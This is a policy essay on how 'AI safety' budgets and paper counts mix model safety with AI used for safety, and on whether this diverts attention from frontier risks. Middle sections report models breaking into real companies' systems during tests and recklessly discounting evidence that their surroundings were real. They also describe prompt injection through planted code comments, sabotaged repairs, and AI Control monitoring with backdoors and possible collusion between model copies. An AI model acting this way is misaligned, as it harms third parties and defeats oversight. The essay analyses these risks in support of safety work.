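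The share also depends on what counts as resilience. In a footnote to *Resilience in the age of AI*, the June 2026 essay that set out the programme, Zaremba includes AI's economic effects in the "broader AI resilience agenda", although the Foundation runs that work separately. Under that definition, the Foundation could add the $250 million for jobs and report $380 million for resilience, almost three times as much, without making any new grants.

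### What "AI resilience" includes

Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI". This is wider than withstanding and recovering from harm. In his comparison with older technologies, he counts as resilience both fire brigades and hydrants, which limit the damage once a fire has started, and insulated wires, which make electricity itself less dangerous.

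He names four areas for the first grants.

| Area | What the Foundation wants to fund | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-resilience | Outbreak detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures | Safety of AI, or overlap work if the defence uses AI |
| Cyber-resilience | Defences for important organisations with little money for security | Mainly overlap work |
| AI model safety | Independent evaluators, checks on models in use, and alignment research | Safety of AI |
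| Young people | Independent research on how AI affects children | Mostly safety of AI |

The classes for the first two areas depend on the attacker using AI, the threat Zaremba stresses. But Bret Taylor, the OpenAI Foundation's chair, wrote in March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the biosecurity work is meant to prepare for both "naturally occurring and AI enabled outbreaks". Against a natural outbreak, a detector that uses AI counts as AI for safety, and an air filter counts as ordinary public health.

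The four areas are clearly named, and only one is model safety, but Zaremba gives a single budget figure for all of them. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, three times what NSF awarded in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The real amount could be far less or far more. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation still linked its resilience programme to the June essay, not to a list of grants.

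A large pooled budget may therefore do more for the safety of AI than a small one with perfectly labelled spending, but outsiders can't check whether this budget does.

According to *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, besides making grants, the Foundation is supposed to act as a moral compass for the company and has the final say on safety and security decisions. Critics quoted there see its donations as a distraction. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. If the board used its power to delay one dangerous model, that could matter more for frontier model risks than the whole resilience budget, and would require no grant money.

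### A grant to detect outbreaks

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received a $17.2 million grant to detect new pathogens faster. Ordinary tests look for known viruses, so they could miss a newly engineered pathogen. SecureBio instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads a broad range of the genetic material in a sample without choosing targets in advance. It samples wastewater and nasal swabs, and aims to cut the time from collecting a sample to having a usable result from fourteen days to three.

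SecureBio already uses an AI system to analyse suspicious results, so part of the project is overlap work. But it expects most of the extra speed to come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better use of computers. Most of this work doesn't need a language model, and it would help against a virus from a bat as well as one from a laboratory. We can use the two-question test to identify which threat and tool a grant names, but not to divide the $17.2 million between them.

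The early warning also wouldn't show whether AI had helped make the pathogen. If the system found an engineered virus on day three, health officials could act sooner, but they would still have to investigate whether the attacker had used a chatbot, and which one.

Another SecureBio team tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. This creates a possible conflict of interest, since SecureBio might be lenient with a company linked to one of its funders. SecureBio restricts that funder's grant to detection, gives the two teams separate leaders and budgets, and says the grant doesn't limit what its staff can publish. These precautions are sensible, but they can't rule out staff gradually becoming reluctant to criticise the company.

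Separately from the Foundation, OpenAI has supported biosecurity in two other ways. It gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative a grant for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI, as Scientific American reported. This is safety of AI, since people can share these warnings without using AI. In May 2026, OpenAI also announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, for vetted developers and US government partners. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published by OpenAI, argues that frontier AI should give defenders an advantage. Giving defenders access to the model is overlap work when the threat comes from AI, and AI for safety when it doesn't. It also gets government agencies using an OpenAI product, which has some commercial value whatever the threat.

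### Finding flaws and repairing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in software so that its maintainers can fix them before attackers exploit them. The project uses AI to manage a risk, and insofar as the attackers use AI too, it also manages a risk of AI.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws. The security firm VulnCheck went through it for a critical review and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Only about 4% of the 5,083 had a recorded fix.

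Some of the other 96% may no longer have been open. A maintainer may have fixed a flaw before anyone updated the ledger, or judged the report a duplicate. Fixes also take time, so a ledger that grows quickly will look worse than one that has stopped growing. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore if the aim is safer software.

AI has made it much faster to find possible flaws in software. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. After that, every hospital or bank that uses the software has to install the new version. A released repair can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

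DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had more encouraging results. The finalists' systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. But the competition measured whether a system could produce a patch, not whether a busy volunteer would accept it or a hospital would install it. The 80% is therefore compatible with the 4%, since AI may be good at writing patches while most flaws remain unfixed.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others for the security of open-source software, whose maintainers were receiving more security reports than ever before (Linux Foundation, 2026). OpenAI also started Patch the Planet, which pairs its models with researchers from the security firm Trail of Bits. The researchers help separate real threats from false alarms, which maintainers otherwise have to do themselves. Digital Trends reports that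 more than 30 open-source projects joined.

In September 2026, OpenAI committed a much larger sum, $1 billion, to help defenders of essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the commitment as subsidised access to its cyber models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026) explains that the commitment isn't a grant fund, and that OpenAI wants defenders to use the access within six months.

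The difference between model access and cash matters when comparing budgets. A water company with $1 million in cash could hire engineers to fix flaws it already knows about. With $1 million of model access, it might find a thousand more flaws but have nobody to fix them, unless the training and technical support fill that gap. The subsidy also costs OpenAI less than its face value if the company counts it at the normal selling price, and some recipients may become paying customers. Adding the $1 billion to the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million would produce a total made up mostly of computing time.

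Comparing the $1 billion with OpenAI's grant of about £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project would be just as misleading. In its announcement, OpenAI says the grant lets the fund support more projects and doesn't influence how it chooses them. The cyber commitment is more than 100 times as large, but it is mainly product access, while the grant funds outside researchers. Neither figure includes what OpenAI spends on safety inside the company.

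### The case for defending society instead of restricting models

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents the best-known argument for resilience. The two computer scientists expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream, near the point where an attack would do harm, because a model usually lacks the context to distinguish misuse from legitimate use. For example, a request for a friendly email inviting customers to click on a link could be for advertising or fraud, and a rule strict enough to block the fraud would also block the advertising. The email provider is better placed to detect the fraud because it can see that the same account has sent the message to 50,000 strangers and that the link leads to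 a fake bank.

They also think keeping powerful models away from most people is fragile. It works only while few organisations can build such a model, and a leak or a cheaper rival can undo it. A patched server or a good email filter keeps working whichever model the attacker has. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies, and might keep defenders from using the tools they need.

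This argument is strong for fraud and many cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that downloadable models catch up with closed ones within months, so safeguards in the leading models can't be a permanent defence.

The case for relying on resilience is weaker where a single successful attack could cause a disaster. A bank can lose money to fraud every day and stay open, but a country can't treat an engineered pandemic as a routine loss. A request to a model for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen is also easier to recognise as suspicious than a request for an email, though legitimate biologists ask similar questions.

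Another difficulty is that gradual adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor count on to give society time, helps attackers if they adopt AI faster than institutions do. A hospital may need a year to approve and install a new security system, while a criminal can use new tools without anyone's approval. The Glasswing ledger also suggests that repairs can be slow even when someone else has found the flaws.

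*International AI Safety Report 2026* gives resilience a more limited role. Bengio and colleagues expect that safeguards will not prevent every incident, and they want society to be able to absorb those that occur and recover. Their measures include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. On this view, a country should both test AI models thoroughly and keep hospital software patched, because either protection can fail.

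Narayanan and Kapoor, like Bengio and colleagues, see a role for both work on models and downstream defences, but the two groups differ mainly on how much protection to expect from each. Someone who doubts that developers can keep dangerous abilities under control for long should put more money into resilience. Someone who thinks some attacks would be too fast or too destructive to recover from should put more into preventing models from helping attackers.

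### When the developer loses control

The argument for downstream defences mostly assumes that a person is misusing a model. It has much less bearing on a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Better email filters, for example, wouldn't detect that a developer's own model had sabotaged an experiment or copied its weights to another computer.

Downstream defences would still help somewhat, because a model that tried to break into a hospital would meet the same patched software as a human attacker. But the model could start inside the developer's network, with passwords and permissions the developer gave it for its work. It might also find flaws that no earlier model had found, so a hospital that had installed every available patch could still be vulnerable.

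Several incidents in 2026 made this less hypothetical. During a test in July, an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed, within about a month, that their models had compromised other companies' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations meant to test how dangerous the models were.

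Anthropic examined four cybersecurity incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

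These cases were partly ordinary engineering mistakes, not a model plotting to get free. A correctly isolated test network would have kept the models in. But the models also had evidence that something was wrong and carried on. A more careful model might have stopped, even with the configuration error.

People can cite these incidents for either side of the argument about resilience. SecureBio concludes that the world will soon need defences that don't depend on any single company's safeguards. This is reasonable, since the companies whose systems the models entered had no control over how the tests were run. It is also reasonable to draw the opposite conclusion, that the developers should have fixed their test environments and their models, because only they could have stopped the problem at its source.

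OpenAI announced its $1 billion for defenders about two months after the Hugging Face breach. The money could help a hospital defend itself against criminals and perhaps against a stray AI agent, but it wouldn't isolate OpenAI's next test from the internet or make the tested model more careful. OpenAI would need to provide separate evidence that it had done either, however much it spends on other people's security.

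### Why AI defences depend on the safety of AI

A defensive tool is only as trustworthy as the model inside it. To repair software, an AI agent needs to read the code, run it, change it and perhaps send the new version to thousands of computers. An attacker would want the same permissions. The more useful the agent is to a defender, the more damage it can do if it makes a mistake, follows an attacker's instructions or ignores the limits of its task.

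Attackers can try to take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, an attacker might write a code comment instructing the agent to send passwords to an outside address. The choice of model can matter a lot, since in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and American models, some followed planted instructions far more often than others.

Ordinary mistakes by an AI repair tool are easier to manage than sabotage. Suppose a tool repairs 1,000 flaws and introduces five new ones. This is a net improvement if the new flaws are no worse than the old ones. But if an attacker controls the tool, or the model itself is working against its users, the new flaws will be where they most help the attacker or the model rather than in random places, and the surrounding repairs will look excellent.

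The number of flaws an AI tool has repaired can't show that the tool is safe. Someone also has to test the model for hidden misbehaviour, limit its permissions and have an independent reviewer check its changes. These steps manage the risks of the AI itself, and skipping them could turn a resilience programme into a new way to attack the systems it protects.

This dependence is weaker when people can check the AI's results by other means. If SecureBio's AI raises a false alarm, scientists can sequence the sample again. If it misses a dangerous pathogen, the delay could cause harm, but hospitals would still notice sick patients. SecureBio also plans to red-team its detection system with its own staff and outside consultants to find gaps an attacker might exploit. People have less chance to catch an error before it does harm when an AI agent changes a power grid's software on its own.

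Managing the risks of AI also depends on using AI to manage risks, though less than the reverse. Developers need good cybersecurity to protect model weights, and AI can help them find security flaws in their own networks. But a laboratory does not need an AI defence tool to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, whereas deploying such a tool responsibly always requires testing the model in it.

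### Using AI to study and monitor AI

Some overlap work directly targets the behaviour of AI systems. It should count as AI safety work even under a strict definition, because both its subject and its purpose are the safety of AI.

Researchers use AI partly because there is too much for people to read. In an early example, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 responded to, based on the text that activated them. They then had GPT-4 predict from each explanation when the neuron would activate, and compared the predictions with the neuron's actual activations. Most of the explanations scored poorly. The method was still useful because it scored each explanation, so the researchers didn't have to trust GPT-4's account.

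AI can also watch for misbehaviour while another model works. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) treated GPT-4 as a capable model that might be working against its users. They had it solve programming problems and try to insert backdoors, hidden flaws that a particular input triggers. GPT-3.5, a weaker model they assumed they could trust, rated how suspicious each solution was. People then checked a small number of the most suspicious ones.

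This arrangement avoids some of the dependence on the stronger model, because the monitor can be less capable than the model it monitors. It only has to detect enough to send the right cases to a person. But it may miss subtle flaws, especially as the gap in capability between the two models widens. Using a copy of the stronger model as the monitor would close the gap, but the two copies might miss the same flaws or cooperate to let a backdoor through. The AI Security Institute's warning that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee makes this a practical concern.

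Monitoring also differs from automated software repair because it can show developers how their models behave. A developer whose AI monitor catches a model writing backdoors can decide not to release that model. Repairing a hospital's software with an AI tool makes the hospital safer, but it doesn't show whether the newest model would try to get around its developer's controls. Both projects are overlap work, and Britain's Systemic Safety Grants could support either, so a funder that wants to know how much it spends on understanding frontier models would have to list them separately.

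## Does the blurring divert attention and money from frontier model risks?

A single document can't show whether the blurring diverted attention or money from frontier model risks. Broader evidence comes from survey experiments, counts of research papers and the timing of political events. None of it tests the effect of the blurring directly, and most of it points to other causes.

### How many AI papers are about safety?

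Recent estimates run from about 2% to 12%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on AI and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They counted 34 safety papers (0.5%) in 2020 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They used one language model to screen every title and abstract, keeping any paper that might be about safety or ethics. They then used another, with longer instructions, to recheck those papers and remove any in which safety or ethics was only a side note. This second step removed 31% of the safety candidates.

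The boundary is still unclear. When Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer repeat the work on a sample, its decisions about which papers to keep matched the original ones 85% of the time.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, uses a much broader definition that includes bias and explainability. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 articles met this definition between 2018 and 2023, only about 2% of AI research. The number grew 312% over the period. ETO's share is smaller than Silva and Oduro's despite the broader definition because ETO counts AI articles of every kind, while Silva and Oduro cover a few selective conferences.

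*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It covers generative AI research at five companies and six American universities up to March 2025, and classes 1,178 of 9,439 papers (12%) as "safety and reliability", a category that includes work on making models more dependable.

### What a search for "safety" brings in

A search for "AI" and "safety" returns both tests of AI models and research on construction and patient safety, such as a model that predicts which hospital patients will fall.

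Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) show in *AI Safety for Everyone* how much sorting a keyword search for AI safety papers needs. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers this found, or 14%. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, weren't motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied to only one narrow field. Many of the discarded papers probably had nothing to do with safety of any kind, since "robust" and "align" are common words in statistics and biology.

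ETO's written rules exclude AI for safety from its count, meaning research that uses AI on safety problems that exist independently in other fields, such as crime prevention and intrusion detection. This rule is close to the two-question test.

The rule is hard to apply to millions of articles. ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple labelling rules, many of them based on keywords, to label the rest and train a classifier. They kept a labelling rule if it was right about at least 74% of the articles it flagged. ETO warns that the final classifier also includes some articles that don't belong.

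By contrast, the *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), mixes AI for safety with the safety of AI in the keywords it uses to count papers. Its keywords for "security" include "fraud detection" and "threat detection" as well as "red teaming" and "safety". Fraud detection is AI for safety. People then checked each paper's category by hand. They would presumably have removed a paper on patient falls, but they could have kept one on bank fraud because it fits Stanford HAI's definition of the category.

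These choices greatly affect the measured growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 168 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2020 and 641 in 2025, a 3.8-fold increase. Silva and Oduro's count, which covers the same six conferences and four others, rose 38-fold. As a share of Silva and Oduro's totals for the six conferences, the papers Stanford HAI counted rose only from about 3.1% to 4.0%.

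Fraud detection probably explains little of this gap. Stanford HAI's keywords include "adversarial attack", a topic that was already popular in 2020, when most work on it involved image classifiers and other narrow models. Silva and Oduro put that work in a separate class, so their count started from a much lower base. They also count interpretability, their largest safety topic, which Stanford HAI files under transparency. The two figures can therefore both be correct, because they measure different things.

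### How misclassification creates growth

In a hypothetical example, a search finds 90% of the papers on the safety of AI, and also half of the papers on using AI for safety.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Papers on the safety of AI | 200 | 400 |
| Papers on AI for safety | 300 | 1,800 |
| Safety-of-AI papers the search finds | 180 | 360 |
| AI-for-safety papers the search finds | 150 | 900 |
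| Reported "AI safety" papers | 330 | 1,260 |
| True share for safety of AI | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Reported share | 3.3% | 6.3% |

Research on the safety of AI has doubled, growing at the same rate as AI research as a whole, but the analyst reports that it has nearly quadrupled and that its share has almost doubled. The analyst overstates the growth because hospitals and builders started using AI faster than researchers started studying its dangers, not because the search got worse.

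If the number of papers on AI for safety had also only doubled, to 600, the search would have returned 660 papers in year 5. That count would still be too high, but the growth rate would be correct. Misclassification therefore inflates growth only when the wrongly included papers grow faster than the correctly included ones.

The same error can hide a decline in research on the safety of AI. If that research had halved to 100 papers, the search would have found 90 of them, plus the 900 on using AI for safety. The reported total would have tripled even though research on the safety of AI had shrunk, and a minister who saw it might reasonably have concluded that safety research needed no more money.

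This problem takes little work to fix. In this example, an analyst who read a random sample of 100 search results from each year would find about 55 papers on the safety of AI in year 1 and 29 in year 5. Applying those proportions to each year's total would show that the number of relevant papers had roughly doubled.

ETO's *AI safety* data could use this check. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of articles with American authors grew by 66%, those with Chinese authors by 365% and those with Indian authors by 1,481%. India may have built up a large field from almost nothing. Some of the growth may also have come from applied work that the classifier wrongly counted as AI safety, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

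### Has safety research shrunk?

Published counts show that research on the safety of AI did not shrink as the blurring spread, which rules out the simplest version of the diversion claim. On Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, its share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, soon after the White House had put its promise about cancer and climate change on a list of safety commitments. The counts can't show whether the share would have grown even faster with clearer wording.

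It is less clear how much of this research addresses frontier model risks. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed were about safety, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrusted models, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72%.

The figure of 28 is too low as a measure of work on frontier model risks. Red-teaming can show that a model will help with an attack, and interpretability may one day show that a model is deceiving its developer. Companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests on their own websites, which a count of conference papers misses. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that a rise in "AI safety" papers means a similar rise in tests for weapons risks, even if the count excluded every paper on patient falls.

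### Does worry about one risk crowd out another?

The best experiments on distraction test nearly the reverse of the claim about blurring. They test whether warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, as critics of these warnings often say. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments on 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain.

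The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and the fourth saw none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

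The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential headlines, first or second study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
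| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 just missed the threshold, and of the six effects in the table only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed it.

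People in the third study also rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments to argue that claims of distraction are usually false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

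The experiments make the reverse claim somewhat less plausible. If reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about biased hiring software, reading about flood forecasts may not make them forget about engineered pathogens. But an extinction headline is bad news about AI, so it could easily make a reader more worried about everything AI does. Good news about a flood model, presented as "AI safety", might instead make a reader think that someone has the dangers under control.

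The group that saw headlines about AI's benefits provides a closer test of the blurring. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can check whether those headlines lowered concern about existential risks. But a story about AI's benefits doesn't claim that AI is safe, so even that check wouldn't test the effect of the blurring itself.

A direct test would be easy to run. One group would read about a flood-forecasting project under the heading "AI safety programme", another would read the same text under "AI for flood defence", and a third would read neither. All three groups would then say how much more the government should spend on testing frontier models. If the first group favoured less spending than the second, the heading would be the cause.

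Even that result would be about ordinary readers, who don't write budgets. A minister with one hour and £10 million has to choose between two things, even if a voter can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts that the experiments count against simple distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

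Analyses of policy documents could help fill this gap, but none seems to test whether using AI for safety displaces attention to the safety of AI. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, comes closest. It uses a framework that separates "strong" stories about AI, such as superintelligence or a force that will transform society, from "weak" ones about particular applications. This partly matches the distinction between using AI to manage risks and managing the risks of AI, because a tool that reads X-rays belongs in a weak story and loss of control in a strong one. But a biased X-ray tool also belongs in a weak story, so the framework can't separate AI as a protection from AI as a danger.

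### Other explanations for the shift

Frontier model risks lost attention at the AI summits, where the number of clauses about them fell from eight at Bletchley Park to none in New Delhi. Politics and money explain this at least as well as confusion does.

The change of government in the United States fits much of the timing. Five days before the Paris summit opened, Dobbe (2025) wrote in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that President Trump's inauguration had set off a rush of investment and that his executive orders were attacking structures that might have supported AI safety norms. Trump had scrapped Biden's order on AI two weeks earlier. That June, his commerce secretary removed "safety" from the name of the American testing institute.

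But the shift began before Trump returned to office. In May 2024, the leaders at Seoul put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Dobbe also cites a French presidency page on "public interest AI", one of the Paris summit's core aims. The page dates from October 2024, a month before the American election. France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI, so both would have had reason to broaden the agenda whoever was president.

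Commercial rivalry increased the pressure. Just before the Paris summit, Chinese developers released systems that rivalled the best American ones and needed fewer resources to train. Dobbe notes that this cast doubt on the assumptions behind America's huge investments. The sums have since grown. In the 2026 Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from frontier models had grown by more than 400% in a year, and that the year's investment in AI was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. A government that hopes to attract some of this money could lose interest in tests that might delay a product, even if it isn't confused about the word "safety".

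Some politicians also said openly that they wanted less attention on extreme risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. A Lords committee listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as more immediate dangers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. The peers clearly understood the choice they were making, even if their priorities were wrong.

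American voters don't seem to have asked for the change. In a 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans expected the government not to go far enough in regulating AI, while 27% expected it to go too far. Even among Republicans, 40% thought it wouldn't go far enough. If the public had confused using AI for safety with making AI safe, and concluded that the problem was solved, fewer people would probably expect too little regulation.

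These causes are hard to separate because they appeared at the same time, and some of them could also produce the blurring. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem for the argument that talk of extinction causes hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT led to more investment in AI, which led to more concern about existential risk.

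The same reasoning applies to blurring. A boom in AI gives ministries more flood and fraud tools to list as safety projects. It also gives governments more to lose from strict testing. Blurring would then increase while attention to frontier model risks fell, even if neither affected the other.

### The revival of concern in 2026

Attention to frontier model risks recovered in 2026 even though governments' terms remained muddled, which suggests that blurring was not the main reason attention had fallen.

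Europe's new powers are the weakest evidence of a revival, although they may matter most in practice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). But these powers follow a timetable from the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, so their start date isn't a sign of new concern. It does show that attention can have effects long after it fades, if it has led legislators to pass a law.

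The EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In this case, the EU delayed the wider agenda while the rules for the most capable models went ahead.

Incidents and resignations explain more of the revival. Between July and September, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". The White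 House accord on frontier models followed in late September and the Paris Call in November. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the break-ins.

The blurring did not stop attention from returning to frontier model risks once there was dramatic news, even though nobody had clarified the vocabulary in the meantime. In late November the British government was still reporting money for model testing and AI-powered cyber defence as a single sum.

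The blurring could still do harm when there is no news of incidents such as a model breaking into a company. Without such news to show them the problem, officials may rely more on lists and totals to judge whether a danger is getting enough money, and a misleading total would then matter more. This is a reasonable worry, but there is no example yet of an official being misled in this way.

### Is the word too broad, too narrow or simply misused?

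People also use three older complaints about "AI safety" as evidence of diversion, and the complaints contradict each other.

One complaint, about concept creep, is that the word "safety" has become so broad that a government can run a large safety programme without ever testing a model for dangerous abilities. The 28 papers in Silva and Oduro's count give this complaint some support, since use of the label has grown far faster than conference research on the gravest risks.

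Silva and Oduro themselves conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that AI safety is too narrow, and that its political influence and money have pulled attention away from harm that people already suffer, especially racism against Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, none names Black communities and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. They concede that this result comes partly from their definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, and found only three that describe racial harm as a safety problem.

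Their figures don't show that safety research replaced ethics research, though. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. Their share fell to 4.2% at the technical conferences, but this could be because other subjects grew faster.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that only 4% of companies' papers deal with high-risk uses and problems after release, such as medical settings and misinformation. It attributes this gap to both commercial motives and a philosophy of existential risk. Commercial motives alone may explain the gap, since a company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its product harms customers.

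Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have a milder objection to the narrow meaning. They accept that extreme risks matter, but think that treating them as the whole subject excludes engineers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extreme risks resist safety measures in general. Research on campaign messages offers some support for this view. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A broader meaning might therefore win more support for regulation, including of frontier models.

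*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, defends attention to extreme risks on the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep extreme risks on the agenda, but it doesn't determine how much of the agenda they should take up.

The researchers who argue over this question seldom cover both AI safety and AI ethics in the same paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by whether they contained typical safety words, typical ethics words or both, and found both in only 9.5% of them.

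The remaining complaint comes from safety engineers, who think AI companies have taken over their vocabulary. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that society must first decide how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then try to show that a plant stayed below the limit, but in a democracy, setting the limit wasn't their job.

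Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now set the limits as well as measure against them. They also argue that companies use established terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", for much weaker checks. A military buyer could then accept a model as "safe" when traditional safety engineering would reject it.

Dobbe adds that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, and can't be built into a model alone. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms, because nobody can list a system's hazards without knowing its use. This approach, like the FAA's test of intended function, works better for a model with a single use than for one that a criminal downloads to make a weapon.

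All three complaints are about harm from AI, so any of them could be right even if flood forecasting and fraud detection have taken no money from model testing.

### Grading the evidence

| Claim | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, budgets and counts mix the two | Strong, but only for some of them | Anyone can check the wording, and the clearest cases need little interpretation |
| Frontier model risks lost attention or money | Fairly strong for attention at the summits until early 2026; weak for money | Safety papers and Britain's testing budget grew, and American federal tables don't show safety spending separately |
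| The blurring caused the loss | Very weak | Other causes fit the timing better, and no record shows an official who made the mistake |

The third claim gets a low grade partly because evidence is missing and partly because some evidence contradicts it. An effect large enough to explain what happened at the summits is unlikely. But a small effect, such as one ministry turning down a testing proposal because its "AI safety" budget already looked large enough, would not show up in any of the data above.

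Finding evidence that the blurring diverts attention and money from frontier model risks would require looking at a ministry's internal records. Researchers could use a freedom-of-information request to get the minutes of spending reviews and grant panels where officials discussed proposals to test AI models.
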